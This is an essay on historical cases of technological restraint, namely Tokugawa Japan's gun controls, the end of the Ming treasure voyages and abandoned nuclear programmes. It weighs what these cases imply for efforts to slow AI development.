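# Japan's guns, Ming China's fleets and the argument over slowing AI

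## What happened to guns in Japan and ocean fleets in Ming China

Tokugawa Japan and Ming China are two of the oldest examples in the argument over slowing artificial intelligence. People who think AI development can be slowed look for societies that have shown restraint with a powerful technology before, meaning any deliberate delay, limit or abandonment. Japan adopted firearms in the sixteenth century and then, by the usual account, gave them up for two centuries or more under the Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled the country from 1603 to 1868. Ming China sent seven huge state fleets into the Indian Ocean between 1405 and 1433, on what are called the treasure voyages, and then stopped. Both look like renunciation, a society's decision to stop using or making a technology it already has. Writers use such a case in three ways. Some use it as an existence proof, a single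 case that shows something is possible, though not likely. Others include it in a base rate, a count of how often something happens across a whole class of cases. Others use it as a warning, in which the country that gave something up was worse off later.

How much the historical detail matters depends on how the case is used. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 1)*, lupusyonderboy's blog essay on Japan's guns, which briefly mentions a concern about AI-run arsenals, relies on the difference between having no precedent and having one imperfect precedent, so its argument can still hold after considerable correction to the history. A base rate is more sensitive to such corrections, because whoever counts the cases has to decide whether a partial reduction qualifies as a renunciation. A warning requires both that the technology was given up and that giving it up caused the later harm.

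### Guns arrive in Japan

Most English-language versions of the Japanese story go back to *Giving Up the Gun*, a short 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College who wanted to show that people can control technology. *A Giant Step Back* (Watt, 1979), a review of the book, repeats its main figures. A Japanese noble bought two arquebuses, early long guns, from Portuguese sailors in 1543. By 1575 one side could field 10,000 gunners in a single battle, and about twenty years later the Japanese landed 40,000 in Korea.

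The outline is sound, but some of the details are uncertain. The 1543 story comes from a chronicle of 1606, and Galindo García (2026) notes in *Tools and regalia* that Japanese armies were already using simpler handguns in the 1520s and that pirates and traders may have brought Southeast Asian guns before the Portuguese came. Nobody doubts that Japanese smiths copied the guns quickly. By 1545 smiths in three places were making matchlocks, which are guns fired by a smouldering cord, and in 1550 one lord asked for five hundred.

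The figure of 10,000 gunners at the battle of Nagashino in 1575 is doubtful. Other accounts give the victor, the warlord Oda Nobunaga, three units of a thousand men each, and Galindo García thinks he had fewer guns than people usually suppose. He also doubts the famous rotating volleys, because some of Nobunaga's officers had taken command of their units only days before and had no time to drill them. The figure of 40,000 gunners in the invasion of Korea is more plausible. Firearm units made up about thirty per cent of Japanese forces by the 1590s, and 40,000 would be roughly a quarter of an invasion army that historians commonly put at a little under 160,000. The Portuguese traveller Mendes Pinto's figure of 300,000 firearms in Japan by 1556 is still repeated, but it is hard to believe because individual lords were then ordering guns by the hundred.

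Morillo (1995), in *Guns and Government*, compared Japan with Europe to test whether gunpowder had created the large infantry armies of the period, and found that in Japan the armies came first. After 1477 the regional lords, the daimyo, had built compact domains with their own taxes, laws and paid soldiers, and some could field tens of thousands of men by the 1540s and 1550s, before guns had spread widely. The lords then bought guns for foot soldiers who were already used to taking orders. So the demand for guns came from rival governments at war with each other. When Tokugawa Ieyasu won at Sekigahara in 1600 and put a single government over the surviving lords, he removed most of the future demand.

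### How the Tokugawa controlled guns

Ieyasu had a precedent in the "sword hunt" ordered in 1588 by Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who had unified the country before him. Its first article required peasants to hand over swords, bows, spears and firearms, but officials mostly collected blades. A list from Kaga province records 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords and 160 spears, but no guns.

The Tokugawa shogunate started with the gunmakers instead. In 1607 it declared Nagahama, the district on Lake Biwa where the Kunitomo gunsmiths worked, the only place allowed to make guns and gunpowder. Its smiths could not travel to other provinces, teach their methods to outsiders or sell a gun without first reporting to Edo (now Tokyo), the shogun's capital. This gave the government a say over every sale, but it also reduced orders. The workshops nearly emptied as smiths turned to making swords and tools or left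 for Sakai, a port near Osaka with its own gun industry.

The shogunate responded by appointing a gun magistrate at Nagahama and paying the smiths a stipend whether they made guns or not, so that they wouldn't need to look for private buyers. By about 1625 four master families and forty ordinary ones lived there on these terms, and by 1632 magistrates were applying similar rules to powder and ammunition. The stipends were probably the cleverest part of the arrangement, because they kept the skill alive where officials could watch it.

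The shogunate also restricted the lords themselves. It made them live in Edo at regular intervals, with large retinues and at ruinous expense, and kept their wives and heirs there, effectively as hostages. Guards at fifty-three checkpoints on the roads to Edo searched for guns going in and noblewomen leaving. These rules made it hard for a lord to find the money and secrecy he needed to rearm. But according to a text on Japanese gunmaking from MLIT, Japan's ministry of land, infrastructure, transport and tourism, the daimyo of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn the trade at Kunitomo and then set up his own gun works, which ran until the nineteenth century.

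The shogunate later introduced licences for villagers' guns. In 1657, after a scare over masterless samurai, it told villages in the Kantō, the region around Edo, that they could use guns to hunt in the mountains and to drive deer and boar off crops. In 1661 it told lords and magistrates there to issue licences to hunters and confiscate other guns. It repeated the order in 1675, which suggests that the first one had not worked well. The shogun Tsunayoshi, who ruled from 1680 to 1709 and wanted a less violent society, extended the system to the whole country and in 1687 appointed a commissioner to find unregistered guns in the Kantō. A farmer's gun legally belonged to his lord. The farmer borrowed it for a season or a year, held a wooden plaque as his permit, and answered to his village, which could take the gun away.

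The figures for how far all this cut gun production are often repeated, but they are weak evidence. Galindo García gives Nagahama's output as 53 large and 334 small matchlocks between 1625 and 1673, and 34 large and 250 small between 1706 and 1714, and calls this a fall. If these are totals, output rose from about eight guns a year to about thirty-two. They would show a fall only if they were yearly orders. Either way, the numbers are tiny for a warrior class of about six per cent of the population, but they don't show how fast production shrank.

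Sakai's figures are more useful. They show that gunmaking there grew for half a century after the controls of 1607, so the government did not simply shut the industry down. Sakai's smiths made about 290 guns a year in the 1620s and about 2,500 a year in the 1660s, with a peak of 3,883 in 1653, even though the Nagahama monopoly should have ended gunmaking in the town. One reason for the growth is that the licence rules created new lawful customers by giving farmers and hunters a recognised reason to own a gun. The number of registered guns peaked in 1666 and 1667. Sakai's output then collapsed, and by 1688 to 1704 it was down to about 500 guns by one estimate and under 50 by another. By 1715 about twenty gunsmiths remained, down from eighty-two. Some of the trade had moved to local smiths, whom the government found harder to supervise.

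### What historians corrected

No shogun ever banned guns, and nobody abolished them in effect either. Kirkus Reviews (1979), in its review of Perrin's book, recognized that guns were never "officially proscribed" but still said the Japanese had in effect abolished them. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) describes how Japanese historians have rejected Perrin's book since the 1980s for lack of archival evidence, while writers on gun control and international relations, including some Japanese ones, kept citing it.

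Archives record large numbers of guns in Tokugawa Japan. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns and the domain's warriors only 200. The lord of Kumamoto counted 1,630 guns among villagers in part of his domain in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. On Shiiba mountain, in the south, 955 households had 436 hunting guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. The small Mibu domain also had to keep 80 guns ready for the shogunate in case of war. Galindo García repeats an estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 firearms in circulation during the period, most of them old but still in working order. Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, adds that the estimate is based on the number of samurai, so the true figure may be far higher.

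One episode in Enomoto's article is hard to reconcile with a gun-free Japan. In 1637 and 1638, peasants at Shimabara and Amakusa, in the far south-west, used firearms in the last big rebellion of the period. A local lord then took 324 guns from the few surviving rebels in his area. The shogunate dismissed him for letting the revolt happen, and his successor gave the guns back in 1639, straight after taking office.

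The purpose of the guns changed. Howell, who worked from village records near Edo, found that for most of the period people thought of them as farm implements. Peasants who rose against their lords sometimes brought guns, but fired them as signals. Lords avoided shooting at peasants, partly because the shogunate restricted it and partly because a lord who did so would lose his standing with the people he governed. Enomoto calls this a kind of social contract. Fear also played a part, since an order of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village that used bows, spears or guns in a quarrel over land or water. The understanding weakened in the nineteenth century, as landless men formed gangs and villagers bought guns outside the licence system. Inspectors who searched for these "hidden guns" in the late 1830s generally registered them and let the owners off. In the village of Sanbagawa, a first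 count found 94 guns and a recount found six more.

Historians also doubt the motive that Perrin stressed, the samurai's contempt for a weapon that let a peasant kill a swordsman. Samurai made marksmanship into a martial art. Between 1608 and 1621, eight schools of gunnery produced seventy-two scrolls of instruction, and in 1620 the shogun added a ceremonial salvo to the New Year rites. Lauro (2012), in *Displaying authority*, traces how guns moved from the battlefield into warrior pageantry. Engelsberg Ideas' *Inventing the Samurai* notes that the production of arms and armour in general fell after the Shimabara rebellion. Peace would explain that broader decline better than a special dislike of gunpowder.

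Morillo gives the simplest explanation, that weapons stopped improving because unification had ended military competition and the rulers wanted stability. The Japanese had known since 1643 of the flintlock, which strikes its own spark and needs no burning cord. A Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721, but in Japan the flintlock never became more than a gift or a curiosity.

Perrin has a few defenders left. The blogger lupusyonderboy, who admits to being no expert, complains that historians slide from "he got the causes wrong" to "it never happened". A later instalment, *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, cites the historian Astroth for the view that the shogunate deliberately kept guns from the daimyo and then had no need to make many itself. That seems fair as far as it goes. Output did collapse in the old gunmaking centres, officials did intend to keep weapons from possible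 rivals, and the remaining guns were out of date by 1800. But this shows only that Japan made fewer guns and stopped improving them, while much of Perrin's story was about a people who rejected the gun.

### Rearmament, and the trouble with dates

An American squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in 1853 and forced Japan open. Some Japanese had foreseen the danger, including the scholar Sakuma Shōzan, who reported in 1842 that Edo's coastal defences were poor. By the time Perry came, the shogunate was short of money and could not both rearm the country and keep its lead over the lords. It let the domains buy their own weapons, at the risk that some would grow too strong to control, and some did. Romanchev (2024) points out that the Japanese used the many weapons that then came in against each other rather than against foreigners, in the civil war around the Meiji Restoration of 1868,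 which ended Tokugawa rule.

People who cite the case say the "ban" lasted anywhere from a century to nearly three hundred years. Watt's review gives both nearly 300 years and 250. Kirkus Reviews gives over 200, counting from 1637, and Enomoto found that the public-health scholar David Hemenway wrote of three centuries from the late 1500s. There was no decree to date it from, so each writer picks a starting point. Perry arrived 246 years after the controls of 1607 and 216 years after the start of the Shimabara rebellion. A figure near 300 requires counting from the sword hunt of 1588, which collected few guns, into the 1870s, when Japan had already been rearming for two decades. The most defensible length is the shortest, a century, which roughly fits the trough in gunmaking from about 1700 until 1805, when the shogunate began issuing edicts about armed gangs.

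### The treasure voyages

China's government gave up its own programme of ocean voyages. The Yongle emperor, who had seized the throne from his nephew in 1402, put Zheng He, a eunuch of his household, in command of the fleets. The first sailed in 1405 with about 27,000 people. The early voyages went through Southeast Asia to Calicut, on the west coast of India, and later ones went on to Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, and to East Africa.

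Most of the men on the voyages were soldiers, and Edward Dreyer, in *Zheng He: China and the Oceans in the Early Ming Dynasty* (2007), sees this as the key to the voyages' purpose. Merchants had used these routes for centuries, so there was little to explore. The fleets carried goods and did some trading, but on Dreyer's reading their main job was to overawe foreign rulers into sending envoys with tribute, which acknowledged the Ming emperor as their superior. Such envoys were useful to an emperor whose claim to the throne was doubtful. Zheng He fought when persuasion failed. His men captured a Chinese pirate chief on Sumatra and carried off a ruler from Ceylon.

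Historians still dispute the size of the largest ships. The official Ming history gives a length of about 440 feet, which would put them among the biggest wooden vessels ever built. Some accept this figure, but Sally Church argued in a 2005 article that a wooden hull of that length would hardly have been seaworthy and that 200 to 250 feet was more likely. Even at Church's figure the ships were very large for their time, but retellings that use the 440-foot figure make the later loss look much greater.

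The total cost of the voyages is unknown because no full accounts survive. The state had to build and repair the ships, pay and feed the crews, and supply silks and other gifts for foreign courts. It was also moving the capital to Beijing, rebuilding the Grand Canal, fighting a long war in Vietnam and sending armies into Mongolia. Of these expenses, the fleets were the easiest to do without.

The voyages ended in stages. Yongle himself suspended them in 1421, after fire destroyed the new palace halls in Beijing. His son stopped them when he took the throne in 1424, and released the finance minister, Xia Yuanji, whom Yongle had imprisoned for objecting to the cost of a Mongolian campaign. The next emperor, Xuande, ordered a seventh voyage in 1430, which returned in 1433. He died in 1435, leaving the throne to a young boy, and no later emperor ordered another voyage.

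Historians disagree about why the voyages ended. One account is that civil officials brought up on Confucian ideas of frugal government won a struggle at court against the eunuchs who ran the voyages. This is probably partly right, but the officials' own class wrote the histories, and the best-known anecdote, in which an official of the war ministry hides or destroys the records of the voyages to prevent a revival, is set in the 1470s, some forty years too late to explain the end. Another explanation is the threat on the northern frontier. The Mongols were a real danger, and the court felt it more in Beijing than it had in Nanjing. But their great victory, in which they captured the emperor, came only in 1449, so it helps explain why no one revived the fleets but not why the voyages stopped.

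Cost and imperial patronage are the explanations that best fit the sequence of events. Finance officials had disliked the expense all along. The voyages paused or resumed as emperors changed their minds, and they ended when the throne passed to a child whose regents had no interest in them.

China lost the state's long-distance fleet and, over the following decades, much of the ability to build one. The historian Jung-pang Lo traced this decline in a 1958 article on the early Ming navy. Ships rotted at their moorings, the yards built fewer and smaller ones, and crews gradually left. One cause predated the last voyage and was unrelated to it. From 1415 the rebuilt Grand Canal carried grain to the north, so the government no longer had to send it by sea and had less reason to keep large transports and the men who could sail them.

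Much Chinese seafaring continued after the treasure voyages ended. Fishing boats and coastal traders kept working. The state still built an occasional ocean-going ship to carry its envoys to the Ryukyu Islands, between Taiwan and Japan, and in 1598 Ming warships fought the Japanese off Korea, in the same war for which Japan had landed its gunners. Private merchants also kept sailing to Southeast Asia, though often in violation of the maritime prohibition, or *haijin*, which restricted private overseas trade and voyages. Popular accounts tend to conflate this prohibition with the end of the treasure voyages, but the first Ming emperor had imposed it by 1371, more than thirty years before Zheng He sailed, and it stayed in force while his fleets were at sea. The court relaxed it in 1567 and licensed private ships to trade abroad from a port in Fujian. There is no known order to support retellings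 in which the court burns the great fleet. These retellings may owe something to sixteenth-century edicts against private ships with two or more masts.

### What each case is a precedent for

The corrected Japanese case is a precedent for central control and slow reduction. A government that had already beaten its rivals gathered the gunmakers where it could watch them, paid them to stay, licensed gun users and let output decline over most of a century. It faced no immediate foreign threat during that time, and it left well over a hundred thousand guns in the country. The case still shows that a state can shrink an arms industry and keep it small, but it does not show that a nation can decide to do without a weapon. Japan should therefore count as a partial case at best in a base rate of renunciations.

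The Ming case is a precedent for cancelling a state programme. The emperor was the fleets' only customer, and when he stopped ordering them there was no private buyer for ships of that size, so no ban or inspections were needed. The case most resembles large public projects that a later government declines to pay for, and a count of restrained technologies that includes the fleets should also include those projects.

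## Japan's guns as an argument against nuclear weapons

Noel Perrin told the story of Japan's guns to make a point about nuclear weapons. When his book *Giving Up the Gun* came out in 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union had roughly fifty thousand nuclear warheads, and many people who hated these weapons thought nobody could get rid of them. Perrin had been a soldier in the Korean War, where, according to an essay on the website of the Nippon Foundation, a Japanese charity, he learned that a Japanese army with guns had reached the Chinese border centuries before the Americans did. This didn't fit the usual picture of samurai with swords, and Perrin published his explanation almost thirty years later.

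### Perrin's argument

The argument has four steps. Watt summarises the first from Perrin's afterword. lupusyonderboy and *Giving Up the Bomb*, a 1980 review in the magazine RAIN, quote Perrin on the other three.

1. Many people believe that nobody can stop technological progress. On this view, once people know how to do something they will do it, and go on doing it, whether or not it is a good idea. Perrin's example was the belief that people who have learned to alter DNA are bound to alter it.
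2. Japan had an advanced weapon and knew how to make and use it.
3. Japan "voluntarily chose" to go back to a more primitive weapon, and succeeded.
4. So progress is not a force outside human control. It is something people "can guide, and direct, and even stop".

The first step is a claim about all technologies, so one counterexample is enough to refute it. Perrin therefore didn't have to show that renunciation is common, or that other countries could copy Japan's methods. He acknowledged that Japan was "no exact analogy" to the nuclear problem. This does little to weaken his argument, because a counterexample doesn't have to resemble the nuclear case closely, but it does limit what he can conclude. If he is right, people have one less excuse for doing nothing about nuclear weapons, but they still don't know how difficult acting would be.

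The corrected history weakens the third step, because the shogunate reduced gunmaking but left a great many guns in use. The step still counts against the view that weapons always improve, but not against the view that people never wholly abandon a weapon that works. The word "voluntarily" also needs care, since the shogunate made the choice and imposed it on the lords and the gunsmiths.

According to Kirkus Reviews, Perrin found that Europeans had also recoiled from guns, and for similar reasons: better weapons killed more people faster and made the individual fighter count for less. The European reaction came to nothing, which makes his case harder to generalise. Dislike of guns can't fully explain why Japan cut back on them when Europe didn't. Japan's rulers had stopped fighting each other, while Europe's had not.

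Perrin also took the story as proof that "a no-growth economy is perfectly compatible with a prosperous and civilized life". In the 1970s, when environmentalists were arguing over the limits to growth, many readers would have cared about this as much as about the guns. Watt replied that he could not see how the episode proved it. He was right, because a country's economy can grow or stagnate whether or not it makes guns.

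The Nippon Foundation essay gives better evidence for this second claim than Perrin's guns do. It describes an economy that saved materials because it had no frontier like America's to exploit. Boats carried Edo's refuse towards the bay, and on the way people sorted out fertiliser for farms, metal for blacksmiths and fuel for public baths. The essay also quotes the English traveller Isabella Bird, who called the plain of Yonezawa, in the north, an "Asiatic Arcadia". But Bird travelled in 1878, ten years after Tokugawa rule ended, and the same book also describes very poor, dirty villages. Japan's population had also grown a great deal in the seventeenth century. It levelled off only in the eighteenth, and there were terrible famines while it was level. Edo Japan may well offer lessons about thrift, but not because of its gun controls.

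### How disarmament writers used the case

*RAIN*, a magazine in Portland, Oregon, about small-scale and environmentally minded technology, reviewed Perrin's book together with *The Dangers of Nuclear War*. That collection came from a symposium held by Pugwash, the international movement of scientists concerned about nuclear weapons. The book's fifteen contributors, who included scientists, military leaders and policy advisers, described the warheads, the likely deaths and the odds of a war, and ended by calling for wisdom, imagination and political will. The reviewer, signed "CC", told readers to start with Perrin because his history would prepare them for the "leap of faith" that the other book required.

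The reviewer uses Perrin's book mainly to encourage people. The Pugwash authors had asked governments to do something that readers could hardly imagine, and Perrin gave an example of a government that had done something similar. The reviewer compares Perrin to David facing Goliath. But RAIN also credits the Tokugawa gun controls to a "wise leader", Ieyasu, and the reviewer does not address the difficulty that nobody was in a position to impose such controls on both Washington and Moscow.

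Heita Kawakatsu, an economic historian, translated *Giving Up the Gun* into Japanese in June 1984 with a subtitle that means "disarmament learned from Japanese history", according to *Noel Perrin*, ameqlist's list of Perrin's books in Japanese translation. A paperback followed in 1991. The Nippon Foundation essay is unsigned but is probably by Kawakatsu too, since it closely follows the comparison between Japan and Europe in his own books. It quotes a passage in which Perrin goes well beyond his earlier caveat and says that Japan's experiment should be "a model for the whole world" as it tries to control nuclear weapons.

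Calling Japan a model is a bigger claim than calling it an existence proof, because others have to be able to copy a model. The differences between Japan in 1607 and the nuclear powers therefore matter a great deal. If the essay quotes him accurately, Perrin made a stronger claim to his Japanese readers than his book had established.

The author, however, finds three of Perrin's reasons for Japan's return to the sword inadequate: a wish to restore a code of ethics that guns had undermined, Japan's reputation abroad as a country too strong to invade, and contempt for a Western culture of guns, Christianity and commerce. He argues that a state's survival depends on its readiness for war, and that no state would stake its survival on ethics or taste alone. He proposes instead that Europeans saw the world in terms of war and peace, while the Japanese, following Ming China, saw it in terms of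 civilisation and barbarism. On this view, rulers who thought as the Japanese did practised "moral politics" and had little reason to build up arms.

This account is open to the same objection as Perrin's, because it also explains a military decision mainly by a set of beliefs, and those beliefs were easier to hold while no foreign power threatened Japan. The essay concedes that Japan was militarily inferior when it met Europe again, as China had already found itself to be in its defeats by Western forces from 1840 onwards. That outcome might well deter a reader looking for a model for disarmament.

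Enomoto discusses two arms control scholars who later put the story to more technical use. Neil Cooper, who taught international relations at Bradford, cited Perrin to argue that the Japanese had come to see guns as illegitimate, partly because they romanticised the sword. Kenki Adachi, at Ritsumeikan University in Kyoto, called the process "norm-grafting", in which people accept a new rule because someone has attached it to a rule they already respect. Here the new rule was against guns and the old one was the samurai code. Japan is a poor example of norm-grafting, because samurai kept practising gunnery and villagers kept owning guns, though the idea may still be useful in arms control.

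Teachers also used the book. Students in a course on culture and technology had to answer reading questions about what conditions let Japan give up the gun, and whether Western culture could give up a destructive technology that "gives power to a certain group" (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2003). The second question is better than the ones most of the book's admirers asked, because it draws attention to the people who would lose by disarming.

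It is hard to judge how much the story influenced the antinuclear movement. Enomoto suggests that it may have fascinated people who dreamed of a world without nuclear weapons, but she names none of them. The people known to have used it are mostly reviewers, scholars and teachers, and none of them based a disarmament proposal on it.

### Objections to the comparison

Watt, a historian of modern Europe, made the most important objection within months of publication. He enjoyed the book but doubted that an episode from a long peace, in a feudal society and a "closed" nation, could settle whether technology can be controlled. People who say that nobody can stop progress usually think each country adopts a weapon because it fears that another will, and the example of a country with no active rivals doesn't test that belief.

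The blogger lupusyonderboy replies that Japan's isolation may be what makes the case interesting, because the Earth is a closed system too. A modern country that gets rid of guns is still in a world full of them, whereas Tokugawa Japan was nearly a world of its own. On this reading, Japan's warring lords correspond to today's nuclear powers, and the shogun's peace to peace among all of them. But he admits that the method then requires a world government, which he barely believes in.

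Some readers accepted Perrin's whole story but drew the opposite political conclusion. Enomoto describes how David Kopel, an American campaigner for gun rights, argued that Japan could remove guns from society only because it was an isolated island under a harsh dictatorship, and that free countries should not want to imitate it. Kopel was writing about private guns, but his objection also applies to the argument against nuclear weapons. Even if Perrin had been right about everything in Japan, his readers would still have had to ask whether they would accept the kind of government that removed the guns.

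Japanese historians of firearms disputed Perrin's facts. The Nippon Foundation essay complains that they received the book coolly and dismissed it over "a few minor factual errors". But their main charge, that he lacked archival evidence, was more serious because it cast doubt on his central claim that the Japanese gave up guns. His thesis could have survived a mistake about the number of guns at one battle, but it could less easily survive without that claim.

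### The problem of reintroduction

Supporters of abolition also had to say what would happen if someone built the weapons again. In *Stepping Back From the Brink*, an April 1984 review in the *Harvard Crimson*, Frankel pressed this point against two leading antinuclear writers, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the journalist Jonathan Schell. He admired Dyson's new book, *Weapons and Hope*, but thought neither man had explained what would prevent a superpower or a terrorist group from reintroducing nuclear weapons once the world had eliminated them. Schell did recognize the difficulty, and the *New York Review of Books* quotes him as calling the nuclear peril "everlasting in its staying power".

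Japan's own history illustrates the problem. For anyone thinking about nuclear weapons, the important part is what happened after Commodore Perry's visit in 1853, which RAIN's reviewer skips, saying only that the visit "ended all that" and that the rest is well known. According to lupusyonderboy, who draws on research that Astroth cites, the shogunate had so little gunmaking capacity left by the middle of the century that it urged the lords to make their own guns, after two centuries of keeping guns away from them. Within a few years of taking power in 1868, the new government took thousands of old matchlocks, which had mattered little for generations, out of storage, fitted them with modern firing mechanisms and used them against rebellious samurai.

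The threat to Japan came from countries that had never disarmed. If every country gave up nuclear weapons, no outside power could threaten them as Perry threatened Japan, and the danger would come from a member of the agreement that cheated or left. That danger would be easier to manage in that inspectors could watch every member, but cheating could also do more harm. A lord who hid a few hundred matchlocks still had to fight the shogun's army, while a government that hid a few warheads could threaten cities when no other country had nuclear weapons.

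Schell published an answer in *The New Yorker* early in 1984 and then as a book, *The Abolition*. Countries would dismantle their warheads but keep the ability to rebuild them within weeks, so that a cheat would expect others to catch up quickly. The Tokugawa stipends, which kept gunmaking skills alive in a few workshops, loosely resembled this idea, but the shogun alone controlled those workshops. Under Schell's plan, several rivals would each be able to rebuild, and in a crisis each would have a reason to start first.

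Dyson's answer, according to Frankel, was to make the abolition of nuclear weapons a moral cause like the campaign against slavery, which had needed patience and compromise as well as conviction. Frankel called this promising but worried that it depended so much on a change in people's consciousness. A strong enough taboo might deter some governments from rebuilding the weapons, but it would be a weaker safeguard against a terrorist group.

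### The argument that weapons disappear when they are useless

Dyson also thought that small, accurate missiles with ordinary explosives were replacing nuclear weapons in some military roles, and that governments would disarm more readily if they saw nuclear weapons as "not only immoral and dangerous but obsolescent". He thought engineers could help by deliberately developing alternatives.

Forty years later, Barash and Wilson (2024) went further in *No, We're Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons*, arguing that nuclear weapons had never been much use. David Barash is a psychologist, and Ward Wilson has written for years against the idea that nuclear weapons work. They were answering people such as General James Cartwright, a former head of US Strategic Command, whom Common Dreams quotes as saying that nobody can "un-invent nuclear weapons". Barash and Wilson agree, but they think it doesn't matter.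 Most technologies, they argue, disappear without a ban when people stop making and using them, even though libraries preserve the knowledge of how to make them.

The best example in the essay, as Common Dreams published it, is the hand mortar, a short, wide-barrelled gun of the 1600s meant to throw an exploding grenade. The soldier primed the gun and put it down, lit the grenade's fuse, pushed the grenade down the barrel, then picked up the gun, aimed and fired. If the gun misfired, the lit grenade was still inside. A bent fuse could set the grenade off early, and the wrong amount of powder could drop it at the soldier's feet or send it far over the enemy. Any army could have adopted hand mortars, but almost none relied on them, so no ban was needed.

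Perrin wanted to show that people can give up something effective, so his story is impressive only if the gun worked. Barash and Wilson accept, in practice, that people seldom do that, and they try to show that nuclear weapons aren't effective. On Perrin's account, a country that gives up a good weapon will always have a reason to reintroduce it. But if nuclear weapons are useless, nobody has a reason to rebuild them, even if the instructions survive.

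Wilson puts the practical case first because he thinks moral appeals would have much more force once people believed that elimination was realistic, as he argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023). As evidence he pointed to the reaction when Vladimir Putin threatened to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. The retired general David Petraeus and the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, were among those who argued that such weapons would be of little use on the battlefield.

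But a weapon can be useless on the battlefield and still prevent an attack. Wilson (2024) addresses this claim in a reply to the analyst Zachary Kallenborn, who had written that nuclear weapons limit how bad a war between great powers can become. Wilson acknowledges that if nuclear weapons do prevent another world war, it is safe and even necessary to keep them. The absence of such a war since 1945 fits the claim but doesn't prove it, because other things changed after 1945 as well. Still, nine governments with very different political systems keep these weapons at great expense. Barash and Wilson say that the weapons mainly benefit the careers of the people who design and deploy them. That might explain why a budget is bloated, but it does not convincingly explain why nine governments each decided to keep the weapons.

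The historical examples are also weaker than they look. Most of the technologies on the list disappeared because something better replaced them, as steel replaced iron and the safety bicycle replaced the high-wheeler. The hand mortar is a real case of abandonment, but armies returned to the idea once reliable impact fuses existed, and American soldiers carried shoulder-fired grenade launchers in Vietnam. Unlike hand mortars, a small hidden stock of nuclear weapons becomes more valuable to its owner as others give theirs up.

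The historians' account of Japan fits this later argument better than it fits Perrin's. Conrad Totman, in a review that lupusyonderboy quotes, wrote that guns "went out of style because war ended", and Peter Lorge held that peace had made them irrelevant, though Astroth disagrees. The blogger says he would be perfectly happy for the world to drop its nuclear arsenals because they had gone out of style. But guns lost most of their military use in Japan only after one side had won the civil wars and disarmed its rivals, whereas the nuclear powers would have to decide that their weapons were useless while they were still rivals.

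## The case that history shows AI can be slowed

Writers who want AI slowed face the same difficulty as the antinuclear writers, because the companies and countries that build it are rivals. But writers on AI have many more cases to draw on than Perrin did, most of them from the twentieth century.

### Maas's list of abandoned technologies

*Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay for legal scholars, collects examples of people holding back from promising technologies. Matthijs Maas, who wrote it as an AI governance researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, started from computer scientist Bill Joy's call in 2000 for the "relinquishment" of technologies too dangerous to develop. Many people thought this hopeless for AI, because anyone who held back would only hand the lead to someone less careful. Maas replied that such restraint has been more common than this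 view predicts.

The first part of his list covers delays. Weavers worked for five thousand years before the flying shuttle, which carries thread quickly across a loom, appeared in 1733. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. He also includes "a 250-year Tokugawa Shogunate firearms ban" as an example of government policy.

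The second part of the list covers technologies that people deliberately dropped or never pursued, and every example is from the twentieth century. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb that was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust" weapons, and a Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early computer network. Zheng He's fleets are in neither part of the list.

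There was no Japanese ban, but correcting the entry hardly damages the essay, because Japan takes up half a line among about twenty examples. Other entries need the same checking. Project West Ford was an American plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. Maas lists it as abandoned, but the United States launched the needles in 1963, and they worked. Communications satellites then made them unnecessary. Maas has acknowledged that many of the roughly 160 candidate cases on the longer list behind the essay needed much more analysis, and that his ratings of how well each one transfers to advanced AI were subjective.

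His most useful entry concerns nuclear weapons. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. This is closer to a real base rate than anything else on the list, because it includes the programmes that continued as well as those that stopped. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so if each programme belonged to a different country, between 71 and 76 per cent of programmes left no lasting arsenal.

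That impressive figure counts each country separately. If a single developer could cause the disaster, preventing it requires everyone to stop, and nine governments did not. The figure is more encouraging for someone who only wants a slower pace, because each country that stays out leaves one fewer competitor to negotiate with.

### Are abandoned technologies under-recorded?

Maas argues in the Verfassungsblog essay that even a long list of abandoned technologies would be incomplete. People remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties, but pay little attention to machines that nobody built. Some decisions left no public record. Other technologies are so absent today that nobody realises anyone ever considered them. And when historians do find an abandoned project, they may assume that its backers stopped because it would never have worked, when the real reason was fear, a treaty or a quarrel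 between ministries.

This is a good reason to think some cases are missing, but we can't tell from it how many. Other errors make restraint look more common than it was. A list of cases can include a project that engineers dropped only because it was useless, and Maas accepts that motives are often hard to establish. Governments also lie about their weapons programmes. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, so for years historians would have mistakenly recorded a success.

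Even a complete list of abandoned technologies would not show how often technologies are abandoned, because that also requires a count of the ones people adopted. The rate would still be unknown if missing cases doubled Maas's 160 candidates to 320.

His claim that the record is better than people at the time often expected is easier to defend, because it only requires comparing what people predicted with what happened. It is also a reason not to treat a widespread feeling that advanced AI is inevitable as strong evidence that it is.

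### What the past cases had and AI lacks

Maas names three features that seem to have helped when a country or company stopped developing a technology on its own. Some technologies needed years of work with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable to sell along the way. In some cases, one institution controlled the whole line of development. In others, the public disliked the technology. Maas judges all three features to be absent or weaker for AI, and he does not claim that the history makes AI easy to slow. He adds that AI also lacks many of the features that have made joint bans on weapons possible. These differences are disanalogies, meaning that they weaken inferences from the earlier cases to AI.

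The Ming fleets, whose only customer was the emperor, had the first two features to an unusual degree. AI developers, by contrast, can sell each model while they work on the next. By September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was preparing a stock market listing expected to value it at more than two trillion dollars, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Several companies were competing with it, so no single owner could cancel the technology.

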